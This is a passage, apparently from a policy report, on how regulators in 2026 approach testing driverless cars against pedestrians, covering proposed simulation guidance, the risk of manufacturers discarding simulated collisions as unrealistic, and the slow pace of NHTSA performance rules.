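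The details on simulation were still changing in the summer. One proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually, within the limits of what the tools can credibly represent. It would also let them test outside the conditions the vehicle is designed for, so an assessor could test a pedestrian encounter that the manufacturer had considered too unlikely.

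In a system that depends on safety cases, a manufacturer whose car avoids 10,000 simulated pedestrians can present the result as evidence of safety, then dismiss the few pedestrians it hit as unrealistic edge cases. Some of those collisions may well be unrealistic, but the same test of realism has to apply to the encounters the car passed, and the manufacturer should set that test before seeing any results. An auditor could ask for the discarded collisions and the reasons for discarding them.

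The US has no federal test of how a driverless car should treat a pedestrian. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (July 2026) announced progress on exemptions and crash reporting, and noted that work on performance requirements had begun. Most of the rule changes under way adapt existing standards to vehicles without a driver, for instance by reconsidering the need for sun visors. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that performance rules have not yet been formally proposed and may not be final under the current administration. NHTSA has also withdrawn AV STEP, its planned voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing driverless vehicles.

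NHTSA expects its eventual tests of driving competence to be "objective, practicable, and repeatable". This favours dummies and scripted pedestrians, which do the same thing every time. A repeatable test will be harder to write for a pedestrian who sees the car slow down, starts to cross and then changes their mind.
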